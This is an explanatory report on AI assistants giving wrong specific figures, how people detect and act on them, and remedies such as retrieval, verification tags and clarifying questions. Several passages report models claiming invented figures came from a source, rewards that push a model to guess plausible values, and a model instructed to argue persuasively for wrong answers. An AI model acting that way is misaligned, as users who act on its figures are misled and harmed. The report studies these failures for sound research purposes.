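All of these results come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and none of the tests covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The kidney and Minecraft tests used models from 2025. In the painkiller test, GPT-5.4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5.6-terra with the standard prompt, which suggests that a newer model doesn't always do better. Anthropic's models improved more steadily on the house plans, where the share of matched quantities within 25% was 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48% for Opus 4.8 and 53% for Fable 5. These models also differ in size and price, so the increase isn't due to time alone.

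## Do people notice wrong figures, and what happens when they act on them?

A wrong answer usually does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the upper reference limit of 7.3. He recovered over a three-week stay.

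### A true statement in the wrong context

The man had read about the harms of salt and noticed that the advice he found covered only sodium. He decided to cut out chloride, the other part of salt. According to the case report, he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning".

The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so only he knows what answer he got. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide. It came with a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

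If the patient received a similar answer, it contained no invented number. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical products, so a test of short factual questions might well count the answer as correct. But it was the wrong answer for someone planning a diet, much as 473 ml is the wrong answer for a British cook who asks about a pint. Asking what the replacement was for would probably have exposed the problem.

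The hospital also got a misleading figure. Its standard blood test counts bromide as chloride, so it gave a high chloride reading of 126 mmol per litre for a man who had been avoiding chloride. Doctors caught the error through a routine calculation, a kind of check the patient did not have for the advice he had followed. They subtract chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, and the result is normally positive, but here it was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. That led them to suspect the chloride reading and, with advice from poison specialists, to identify bromide as the likely cause.

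Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment and users should not rely on the output as their only source of information.

### A tide time and a packing list

In another case, the figure itself was wrong. Two people had crossed to Sully Island in South Wales, which a causeway joins to the mainland at low tide. Tangermann's *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was*, which draws on the local news site WalesOnline, reports that one of them said ChatGPT had given 9:30 a.m. as the time of low tide. When they tried to wade back, a restaurant owner on the shore used a megaphone to warn them to turn around. Upworthy's *ChatGPT told hikers to cross the river at high tide* dates the incident to 14 October 2025. The RNLI, Britain's lifeboat charity,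 warns that water can run through the channel at about 8 miles an hour, fast enough to knock over someone standing mid-calf deep.

Low tide comes roughly 50 minutes later each day, so 9:30 a.m. would have been about right on some other date. ChatGPT may have reproduced a real time for the wrong day or made one up. The two walkers couldn't have told which from the answer, and the danger was the same either way.

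The evidence is less clear for three novice climbers rescued from Mount Shasta in California in August 2026, who had used Google's Gemini to decide what to pack. ABC7 Chicago's *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes the sheriff's office as saying that Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed. Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* gives the fullest timeline. The climbers left camp at 3 a.m. with supplies for an eight-hour climb and reached the summit at 7 p.m., 16 hours later. On the way down, the phone they were using to navigate died and one of them injured a knee. They spent the night in a canyon at about 11,000 feet, short of food, water and warm clothing.

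The news reports don't give the amounts Gemini recommended, and it isn't clear whether the estimate of eight hours came from Gemini or from the climbers. If the climbers asked what to take for eight hours, the amounts may have been reasonable for a climb of that length, and the mistake would have been underestimating how long the climb would take.

The climbers also made poor decisions unrelated to the packing list. They reached the summit seven hours after the recommended turnaround time of noon. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, said the AI's advice "wasn't terrible information" but that relying on AI could make inexperienced hikers overconfident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026).

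### How well people spot errors

People can be good at finding errors if they know the subject and are looking for them. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1. Two of the solutions were wrong, and 36 students rejected one of these and 34 rejected the other. The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the correct ones.

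These students had several advantages over an ordinary user. They had studied the subject, and the survey had already asked them how confident they were at detecting hallucinations. Half of the solutions were also wrong, so a rejection was more likely to be right than it usually would be. If only 10 out of 100 answers were wrong, students with the same error rates would catch about nine of them but also reject 19 correct ones, so two-thirds of their rejections would be mistakes.

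Students who used AI more often were somewhat less accurate (rank correlation −0.36). The sample, 38 people answering four questions each, is too small to support a firm conclusion, and the study can't show whether frequent use made students less careful.

Deutsch and Oca also asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times. On two of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer every time. A student who checked those answers by asking again would have become more confident in an error.

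People do much worse outside their own field. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 adults, most of whom lacked specialist knowledge of the topics. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When participants read the models' normal explanations, they rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking the answers by the models' own token probabilities gave 75% to 78%.

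In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time. The model was right on 39% of those same questions, so overruling it made the results slightly worse.

Someone asking how much concrete to buy is probably more like these participants than like the engineering students, because a person who already knew the yield of a bag would have less reason to ask. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments are old, but the errors that newer models still make aren't necessarily easier to spot, and may be harder.

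### Confidence, length and precision

People who don't know a subject tend to judge an answer by how it is written. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident, for all three models and both types of question. However, wrong specifics usually come without any expression of doubt.

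Participants also trusted answers more when they came with longer explanations. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with the long explanations and 57% with the version that had no explanation.

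Steyvers and colleagues also tested wording that matched the model's internal confidence. With this wording, participants became better at judging which answers were likely to be right, but their own answers were no more accurate.

The effect of apparent certainty isn't always large. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether its advice was correct changed their ratings by only about 0.14 points.

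None of these experiments varied the precision of a number, so they don't show whether a reader would trust "13.7 litres" more than "about 14 litres". The first would probably look measured or calculated, though.

Noticing a problem with advice doesn't always stop people from being influenced by it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) found that obviously bad health advice from a language model moved the opinions of 40% to 78% of recipients, although 42% of recipients had complained about its quality. Where 78% were influenced, at least a fifth of recipients must have both complained about the advice and moved towards it.

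### Trust when nobody reveals the right answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is by using it repeatedly. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts alone, then discussed five of them with a language model and answered those again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for in each conversation. In the first four, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

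The 123 participants in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the final question was one that the participant had been unsure about, and the model was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, which had 420 participants, the final question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer to the final question.

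| Experiment | Correct answers revealed | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the correct answers, they became more wary of a model that kept making mistakes. Otherwise, its record made no reliable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants had been so unsure that the researchers expected roughly 40% of them to switch by chance, which makes the percentages for those experiments look less extreme. Chance switching doesn't explain the result of Experiment 3, where participants' average confidence in the right answer had been 95% and the expected rate was about 3%.

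The model's arguments mattered more than its answer alone. In Experiment 3, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the model adopted the supposedly correct option, compared with 17% of those who saw only a message naming it. A wrong bag yield may therefore be more persuasive with a fluent explanation than on its own.

The experiments probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary hallucination. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and let it give false information, whereas an assistant that has made a mistake may correct itself when the user objects. In the first three experiments, Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

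The finding about feedback applies more directly to practical advice, because the timing and clarity of feedback vary so much between tasks. Someone at the shore can see within hours that a tide time was wrong. Someone who followed an assistant's estimate and has three tins of paint left over may blame careless measuring. A person can therefore use an assistant for years without learning which kinds of figures it gets wrong.

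### Physical work with a model's help

A randomised trial can measure whether people complete the work, which avoids some of the problems of judging answers on a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory, where they worked alone and without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to have internet access without language models, and 77 to have internet access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

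Four of the 77 participants with models completed the main workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). That was too few successes to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but its range, 0.74 to 2.62, was also consistent with no benefit.

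The trial doesn't isolate hallucination as the cause of the failures. The researchers didn't vary whether the advice was right, and a novice with perfect instructions could still fail through lack of manual skill or time. More than 90% of the group without models failed too. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the work.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

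Newer models have since replaced those in the trial, so the completion rates are weak evidence of what a novice could do today. Laboratory work is also harder than most household jobs. Following a recipe or fitting a shelf takes less skill, so a single wrong figure can more easily determine the result.

### Websites, friends and professionals

People were getting wrong figures long before chatbots existed. In June 2023, rescuers helped two adults and a child whose vehicle was stuck on the causeway to Holy Island in north-east England. The group had been reading the council's safe crossing times for 2022, according to Planet Radio's *Mix-up with tide times blamed for latest rescue from Holy Island causeway* (2023). Those times may have been right for 2022, so this too was an error of context.

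A correct figure can also mislead someone who doesn't know how to use it. Bro Radio's *Sully Island visitors caught out by high tide* describes two women who had followed safety advice and looked up the time of high tide, which was 8 p.m. They started back just before 5 p.m., but the causeway was already impassable. According to the RNLI, 15% of people have been trapped or nearly trapped by a rising tide, and chatbots can account for only a small part of that.

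Rescue numbers also show no clear effect from AI advice so far. Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, reports that the share of visitors to Grand Teton National Park who used AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. But the rangers at Mount Shasta, who handle about a dozen rescues a year, were having an average year in 2026. Wyoming had recorded 312 search and rescue calls by October, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 385, below 2025 but close to 2024. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest increase in AI-related accidents, and most wrong advice never leads to a rescue.

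Only some of the experiments compare models with another source. Hong and colleagues' trial compared models plus the internet with the internet alone and found no significant difference in completion. Deutsch and Oca and Steyvers and colleagues tested people only on answers from a model, so their results can't show whether readers would have spotted errors better in a textbook or on a website. In the house-plan test, professional estimators got far fewer quantities badly wrong than general-purpose models did, but the test didn't examine whether customers would notice the errors.

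Jones and colleagues made the most direct comparison between human and AI advisers in their fourth experiment, which had 263 final conversations. The human advisers were other participants, not professionals, and the AI adviser was GPT-5. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. The table shows how often each adviser changed the participant's mind on the final question.

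| Adviser | When arguing for the right answer | When arguing for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

Participants seem to have resisted a wrong person better than a wrong model, although the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, which may have made them more convincing. The experiment assigned the advisers their answers, so it compares how persuasive they were, not how often they would make mistakes when choosing their own answers.

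A fair comparison of practical advice would put the same questions to a chatbot, a search engine and a tradesperson, then count the wrong figures and how many of them users caught. The sources also differ in what a user can check. A printed tide table shows the year, the location and the times for neighboring days, so someone who reads the wrong row may notice. A chatbot that answers only "9:30 a.m." gives the user none of this context unless they ask for the source.

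## What reduces wrong specifics?

Most remedies remove only one kind of error, and some make another kind more likely. For example, a model can look up a bag's yield but assume the wrong depth, or ask the user for the depth but misremember the yield.

### Looking up the figure

With retrieval, software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The model can then copy a yield from a data sheet instead of recalling it from training.

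*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how much giving a model the right passage helps it answer questions about drug doses. The test had 249 questions with answers in milligrams, based on pages from UpToDate, a reference site for doctors. GPT-4o answered 57.8% correctly from memory and 86.3% when the prompt included the right passage, so it still got about one in seven wrong when given the answer. Adding four similar documents lowered its accuracy to 81.9% and lowered Claude Opus's from 82.7% to 71.9%. A search that returns five data sheets may be less useful than one that returns only the right sheet.

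The researchers also altered the doses in the passages, multiplying them by factors from 0.1 to 10. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It copied the dose in the passage when that was 30 or 45 mg, but when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model repeated its own wrong answer of 20 mg. If such an answer cited the passage, the reader would have no reason to suspect that the figure came from elsewhere.

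More often, models copied the error. Across all six subjects in the test, when the model knew the right answer and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the passage's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Both were less likely to adopt a figure far from their own. Wu and colleagues then tried keeping whichever answer had the higher token probability, after adjusting for the model's greater confidence when it has a passage to read. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. But by the researchers' measure, GPT-4o also kept its own wrong answer despite a correct passage more often, up from 2.1% to 8.5%.

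Newer models follow documents even more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 trivia questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then saw the same sentence, introduced as a new source that contradicted their answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. An assistant is therefore more likely to use the figure on a label if it searches before answering than if it answers first and checks afterwards.

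Models are less likely to follow a document that seems implausible. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions using only a passage. Its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the passage contradicted the model's own answer with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with that answer. Conflicts made little difference when a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Having an assistant quote the relevant line of a data sheet before using the number may therefore help, although the experiment didn't test quantities.

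For a bag of concrete, the more likely problem is a plausible figure for the wrong product. A yield of 0.0125 cubic metres is right for one manufacturer's 25 kg bag but looks reasonable for a 20 kg bag, so a model would probably use it for the 20 kg bag too. Retrieval can correct a figure the model has memorised wrongly, but only if the search finds the right document.

### Calculating with code

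A short program prevents arithmetic slips and most unit errors, but not wrong inputs. A model given any usable number may fail to flag that the real one is missing. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem asked for the total price of 14 items but left out the price per item. When the only added information was that the seller was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the added text was "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it answered $42. Accepting a price supplied in the question is reasonable, but in another test models sometimes claimed that an invented figure came from the source passage.

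Replacing the model with fixed rules doesn't work well either. Kousar and colleagues wrote a program that extracted the drug, dose and timing from their painkiller questions and checked them against the label's limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 34% of those right. The limits are simple, so the difficulty was presumably in extracting the facts from everyday language. Language models are much better at this, so there is good reason to have the model extract the facts and a program do the sums. If the model misread the question, the total could still be wrong.

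### Marking figures that match a source

A model can miscopy a figure even with the right data sheet in the prompt. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a protocol in which ordinary software, not the model, decides whether to display a number as verified. Solatorio works at the World Bank and designed the protocol with official statistics in mind. For a bag of concrete, it would work as follows:

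1. A search tool returns the yield as a structured record, called a claim. The claim contains an identifier, the product, the value and the unit, such as 0.0093 cubic metres for Boral's 20 kg bag.
2. The model writes its answer and puts the yield inside a tag that contains the claim's identifier.
3. A separate program finds that claim and compares the two values under a rule set in advance. The rule can require an exact match or allow rounding. It can also accept equivalent forms, such as 5K for 5,000, or a small difference if the text includes a word such as "about".
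4. The display adds a mark to the number if the values match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

The software that displays the answer adds the mark, so the model can't produce it by writing "verified" in its answer. The check takes very little computing time. The main work is turning the manufacturers' labels into structured records.

The choice of rule affects which errors the program catches. In Solatorio's demonstration, the source gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, which triggered a warning under the exact-match rule. Allowing rounding would avoid that false alarm but could let a harmful error through. Boral's yield of 0.0093 rounds to 0.01 at two decimal places, so the program would verify 0.01, and the order for the slab would fall from 130 bags to 120.

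The protocol can't check whether the source is correct or the model's reasoning is sound, and it doesn't check whether the claim fits the question. If the model accurately copied the yield of a 25 kg bag for someone buying 20 kg bags, the protocol would still mark the number. It wouldn't mark the total number of bags, because that number is calculated and doesn't appear in the source. Solatorio suggests extending the protocol to calculated values, and warns that users may take a mark on one number as approval of the whole answer.

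The protocol also depends on the model tagging its numbers. Solatorio proves that a marked number must match a claim under the chosen rule, but doesn't measure how many wrong figures the system would prevent in practice.

### Asking for missing measurements

The depth of a user's slab isn't on any label, so the model has to ask for it. Huang and colleagues explain that this kind of gap is hard to notice because the question is clear without the depth, and nothing in the wording shows that a number is missing. Ambiguity is easier to spot because the word with competing meanings is in the question, as when a cook asks about a "pint".

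Models seldom ask for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that more than half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. The models tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better.

Part of the problem is that models rarely ask for clarification, even though they can often recognize an ambiguous question. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. When told to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. When simply told to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

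Retrieval can make clarifying questions even rarer. Adding relevant passages had this effect in Su and Cardie's experiment, although it improved the answers. Kousar and colleagues found a similar effect with questions about painkillers. GPT-5.4-mini identified 69% of the questions that lacked necessary information, but only 33% when the prompt included the dosing limits. Finding the yield of a bag might likewise make a model less likely to detect that the depth is missing, so it is safer to ask for missing details before searching.

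A checklist in the prompt can make a model more careful, sometimes too careful. Kousar and colleagues told the models to check the drug's strength, earlier doses, the time since the last one, the 24-hour total and any missing information. With the checklist, all eight models approved fewer prohibited doses and recognized more of the unclear cases. GPT-5.4-mini's approvals of prohibited doses fell from 23% to zero, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 62% to 31%, mostly because it stopped giving definite answers to questions that had them. Combining the checklist with the dosing limits worked better. Accuracy rose for seven of the eight models and wrongful approvals fell for seven, though the typical improvements were only 3 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

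Newer models differ in how they handle obviously incomplete messages. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), experimenters cut off the second half of the user's last message. GPT-5.5 responded to one such message with a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression and didn't mention that anything was missing. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected that another message had been cut off, but guessed the rest and answered anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of confident answers to incomplete messages, about 8%.

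#### What a question is worth

Models can do much better when they ask for missing information. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gave coding models 100 software projects with incomplete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 6% when it couldn't contact the client and 49% when it could ask questions. GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 39%. The reported gaps imply that the models would have scored about 75% and 71% with the full requirements from the start, so their questions recovered only part of the missing information.

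When a user asks how much of a supply they need, choosing the right question to ask back is probably not the model's main difficulty. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems with one missing fact and a list of possible questions, including an option to say that none was needed. The leading models at the time chose correctly on more than 80% of school maths problems, which resemble a slab calculation, but on less than half of logic and planning problems.

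Questions also take up the user's time, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) works out when to ask in a block-building task. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a question costs 5. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points if the reply makes the instruction clear, so guessing is better only if the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. When an instruction left out the number of blocks, the system's best guess was right about 65% of the time, so it asked.

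More generally, if a right answer gains *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and a question costs *k*, the model should ask whenever

*p* < 1 − *k*/(*g* + *l*)

Suppose a wrong guess about the depth would waste $100 of concrete, and answering a question would take $1 worth of the user's time. The model should then ask unless it is more than 99% sure of the depth. If a wrong guess would waste only a cheap packet of seeds, the model could reasonably guess.

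### Asking the same question again

As in the SimpleQA experiment, software can catch unstable guesses by asking a model the same question twice and withholding the answer if the attempts disagree. A user can do the same by hand, but it works better with a new chat each time, because a model is more likely to repeat an answer that is already in the chat.

Suppose a model gives 100 figures. It always gets 70 of them right, gives the same wrong value every time for each of another 10, and guesses the other 20 by choosing at random among five values, one of which is correct. The table shows the average result of accepting a figure only if all attempts agree.

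| Attempts | Figures given | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 74 | 26 | 26% |
| 2 | 84 | 70.8 | 13.2 | 16% |
| 3 | 80.8 | 70.2 | 10.6 | 13% |

A second attempt removes half of the errors and only about three correct answers, but it doubles the computation. Further attempts help little because the 10 repeated errors always remain.

Models can very often repeat the same error, so agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that a figure is right. Kousar and colleagues asked each painkiller question five times, and GPT-5.6-terra's decisions matched its most common answer 93.6% of the time, yet only 54.8% of its final decisions were correct. All eight models were more consistent than accurate, by 25 to 40 percentage points. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust a figure, so checking for agreement would have worked better on the kidney patients' antibiotic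 doses, where some chatbots' answers varied severalfold between attempts.

### Training on complete instructions

Developers can also change the model itself. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models to write better how-to instructions, using 100,000 procedures from the web. Each model wrote eight versions of the instructions for each task. A version earned a reward if their judge, How2Judge, found no critical failure in it, and further rewards for correct numbering and for staying close to the length of the reference procedure.

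The table shows the percentage of procedures without a critical failure, before and after training. Two other judges scored the same answers, to check that any improvement wasn't specific to How2Judge.

| Model | Before | After | Gain | Gain judged by GPT-5 | Gain judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
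| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 27.3 | 37.9 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

The gains were usually smaller with the outside judges but didn't disappear. The models' average results hardly changed on 12 other tests, which covered subjects such as maths and coding.

The length reward was essential. It gave full credit to answers within 20% of the reference length and progressively less to others. Without it, Qwen3-4B reached 54.4% and Qwen3-8B reached 67.0%, almost the same as GPT-5's 68.0%, but their answers grew to 1.34 and 1.53 times the reference length. Some of the extra text may have added useful details, but How2Judge also tends to give longer answers higher scores, so much of the apparent gain was probably spurious.

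Training the models to imitate the reference procedures lowered the scores of three already post-trained models by 1 to 8 percentage points. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model one way of writing each procedure, while the reward accepts any version that would work.

Like the original scores, these results don't show whether the models got more quantities right. The results by topic suggest the models learned general habits more than facts. Qwen3-8B's score on cooking tasks rose from 42.2% to 50.3% after training on cooking alone, and to 49.7% after training only on science, maths and technology. A model is unlikely to learn oven temperatures from laboratory instructions, though it could learn to include a temperature.

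The reward could even encourage guessing. How2Judge counts a refusal or a missing temperature as a critical failure, so a model that is uncertain about the temperature has a better chance of passing if it writes a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive in tests that give no credit for abstaining.

### Training to abstain or to state confidence

Developers can instead reward a model for stopping when it lacks information. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes such training and gives an example of the fault it is meant to correct. A maths problem gave the number of sheets of paper in a bunch, a bundle and a heap, along with the total, but left out what the unknown *x* stood for. Before training, the model repeatedly tried to solve the problem, even though the prompt told it to answer "insufficient information" if necessary.

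A model that abstains more often also withholds some correct answers. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 figures right, but declines to give 30 of the 100. If it picks those 30 at random, it avoids about 12 errors but withholds about 18 correct figures. If only a tenth of the figures it declines would have been right, it avoids 27 errors and withholds 3 correct figures. Training a model to abstain more often is therefore worthwhile only if it can distinguish its doubtful figures from its reliable ones.

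A model can decline many questions without losing many correct answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions but gave almost as many correct answers as o4-mini. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain.

Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately would let it keep answering when it is unsure. Suppose the model gives a figure and states the chance *c* that it is right, and the training procedure subtracts (*c* − *y*)² from its reward, where *y* is 1 for a correct figure and 0 for a wrong one. If the figure has a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.57 for claiming 90% confidence and 0.21 for claiming 30%, which is the lowest possible. The reward must also include something for being correct, or the model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong figure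 with 0% confidence. The user then has to decide what to do with a figure that is only 30% likely to be right, which is easier if the figure concerns paint than if it concerns medicine.

### Applying the remedies to the slab

Suppose someone asks how many bags of concrete they need for a slab measuring 4 by 3 metres. The assistant should first ask how thick the slab will be and which bags the shop sells. The user answers 10 cm and Boral's 20 kg bags. The assistant then finds the data sheet and quotes the line that gives the yield per bag, 0.0093 cubic metres. Quoting the line matters because another line on the same sheet implies a yield of 0.011. A program then calculates that the job needs 130 bags.

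The ground is rarely perfectly flat, so the assistant should add a range. If the average depth could be from 9 to 11 cm, the slab needs 117 to 142 bags. The user can buy towards the upper end if a second trip would be expensive.

| Step | Error it removes | Error that can remain | What the user can check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the depth and bag size | Silent assumption | Wrong measurement by the user | Measure the depth in several places |
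| Look up the yield | Misremembered rate | Wrong product or faulty data sheet | Read the weight and yield on the bag |
| Calculate with a program | Arithmetic or unit slip | Wrong input | Repeat the sum on a phone |
| Give a range | False precision | Range that is too narrow | Redo the sum for the shallowest and deepest likely averages |

None of the experiments above tested all four steps together. If an assistant skips them and answers only "120 bags", the user can still check the answer by multiplying it by the yield printed on the bag. 120 × 0.0093 is about 1.12 cubic metres, less than the 1.2 the slab needs.
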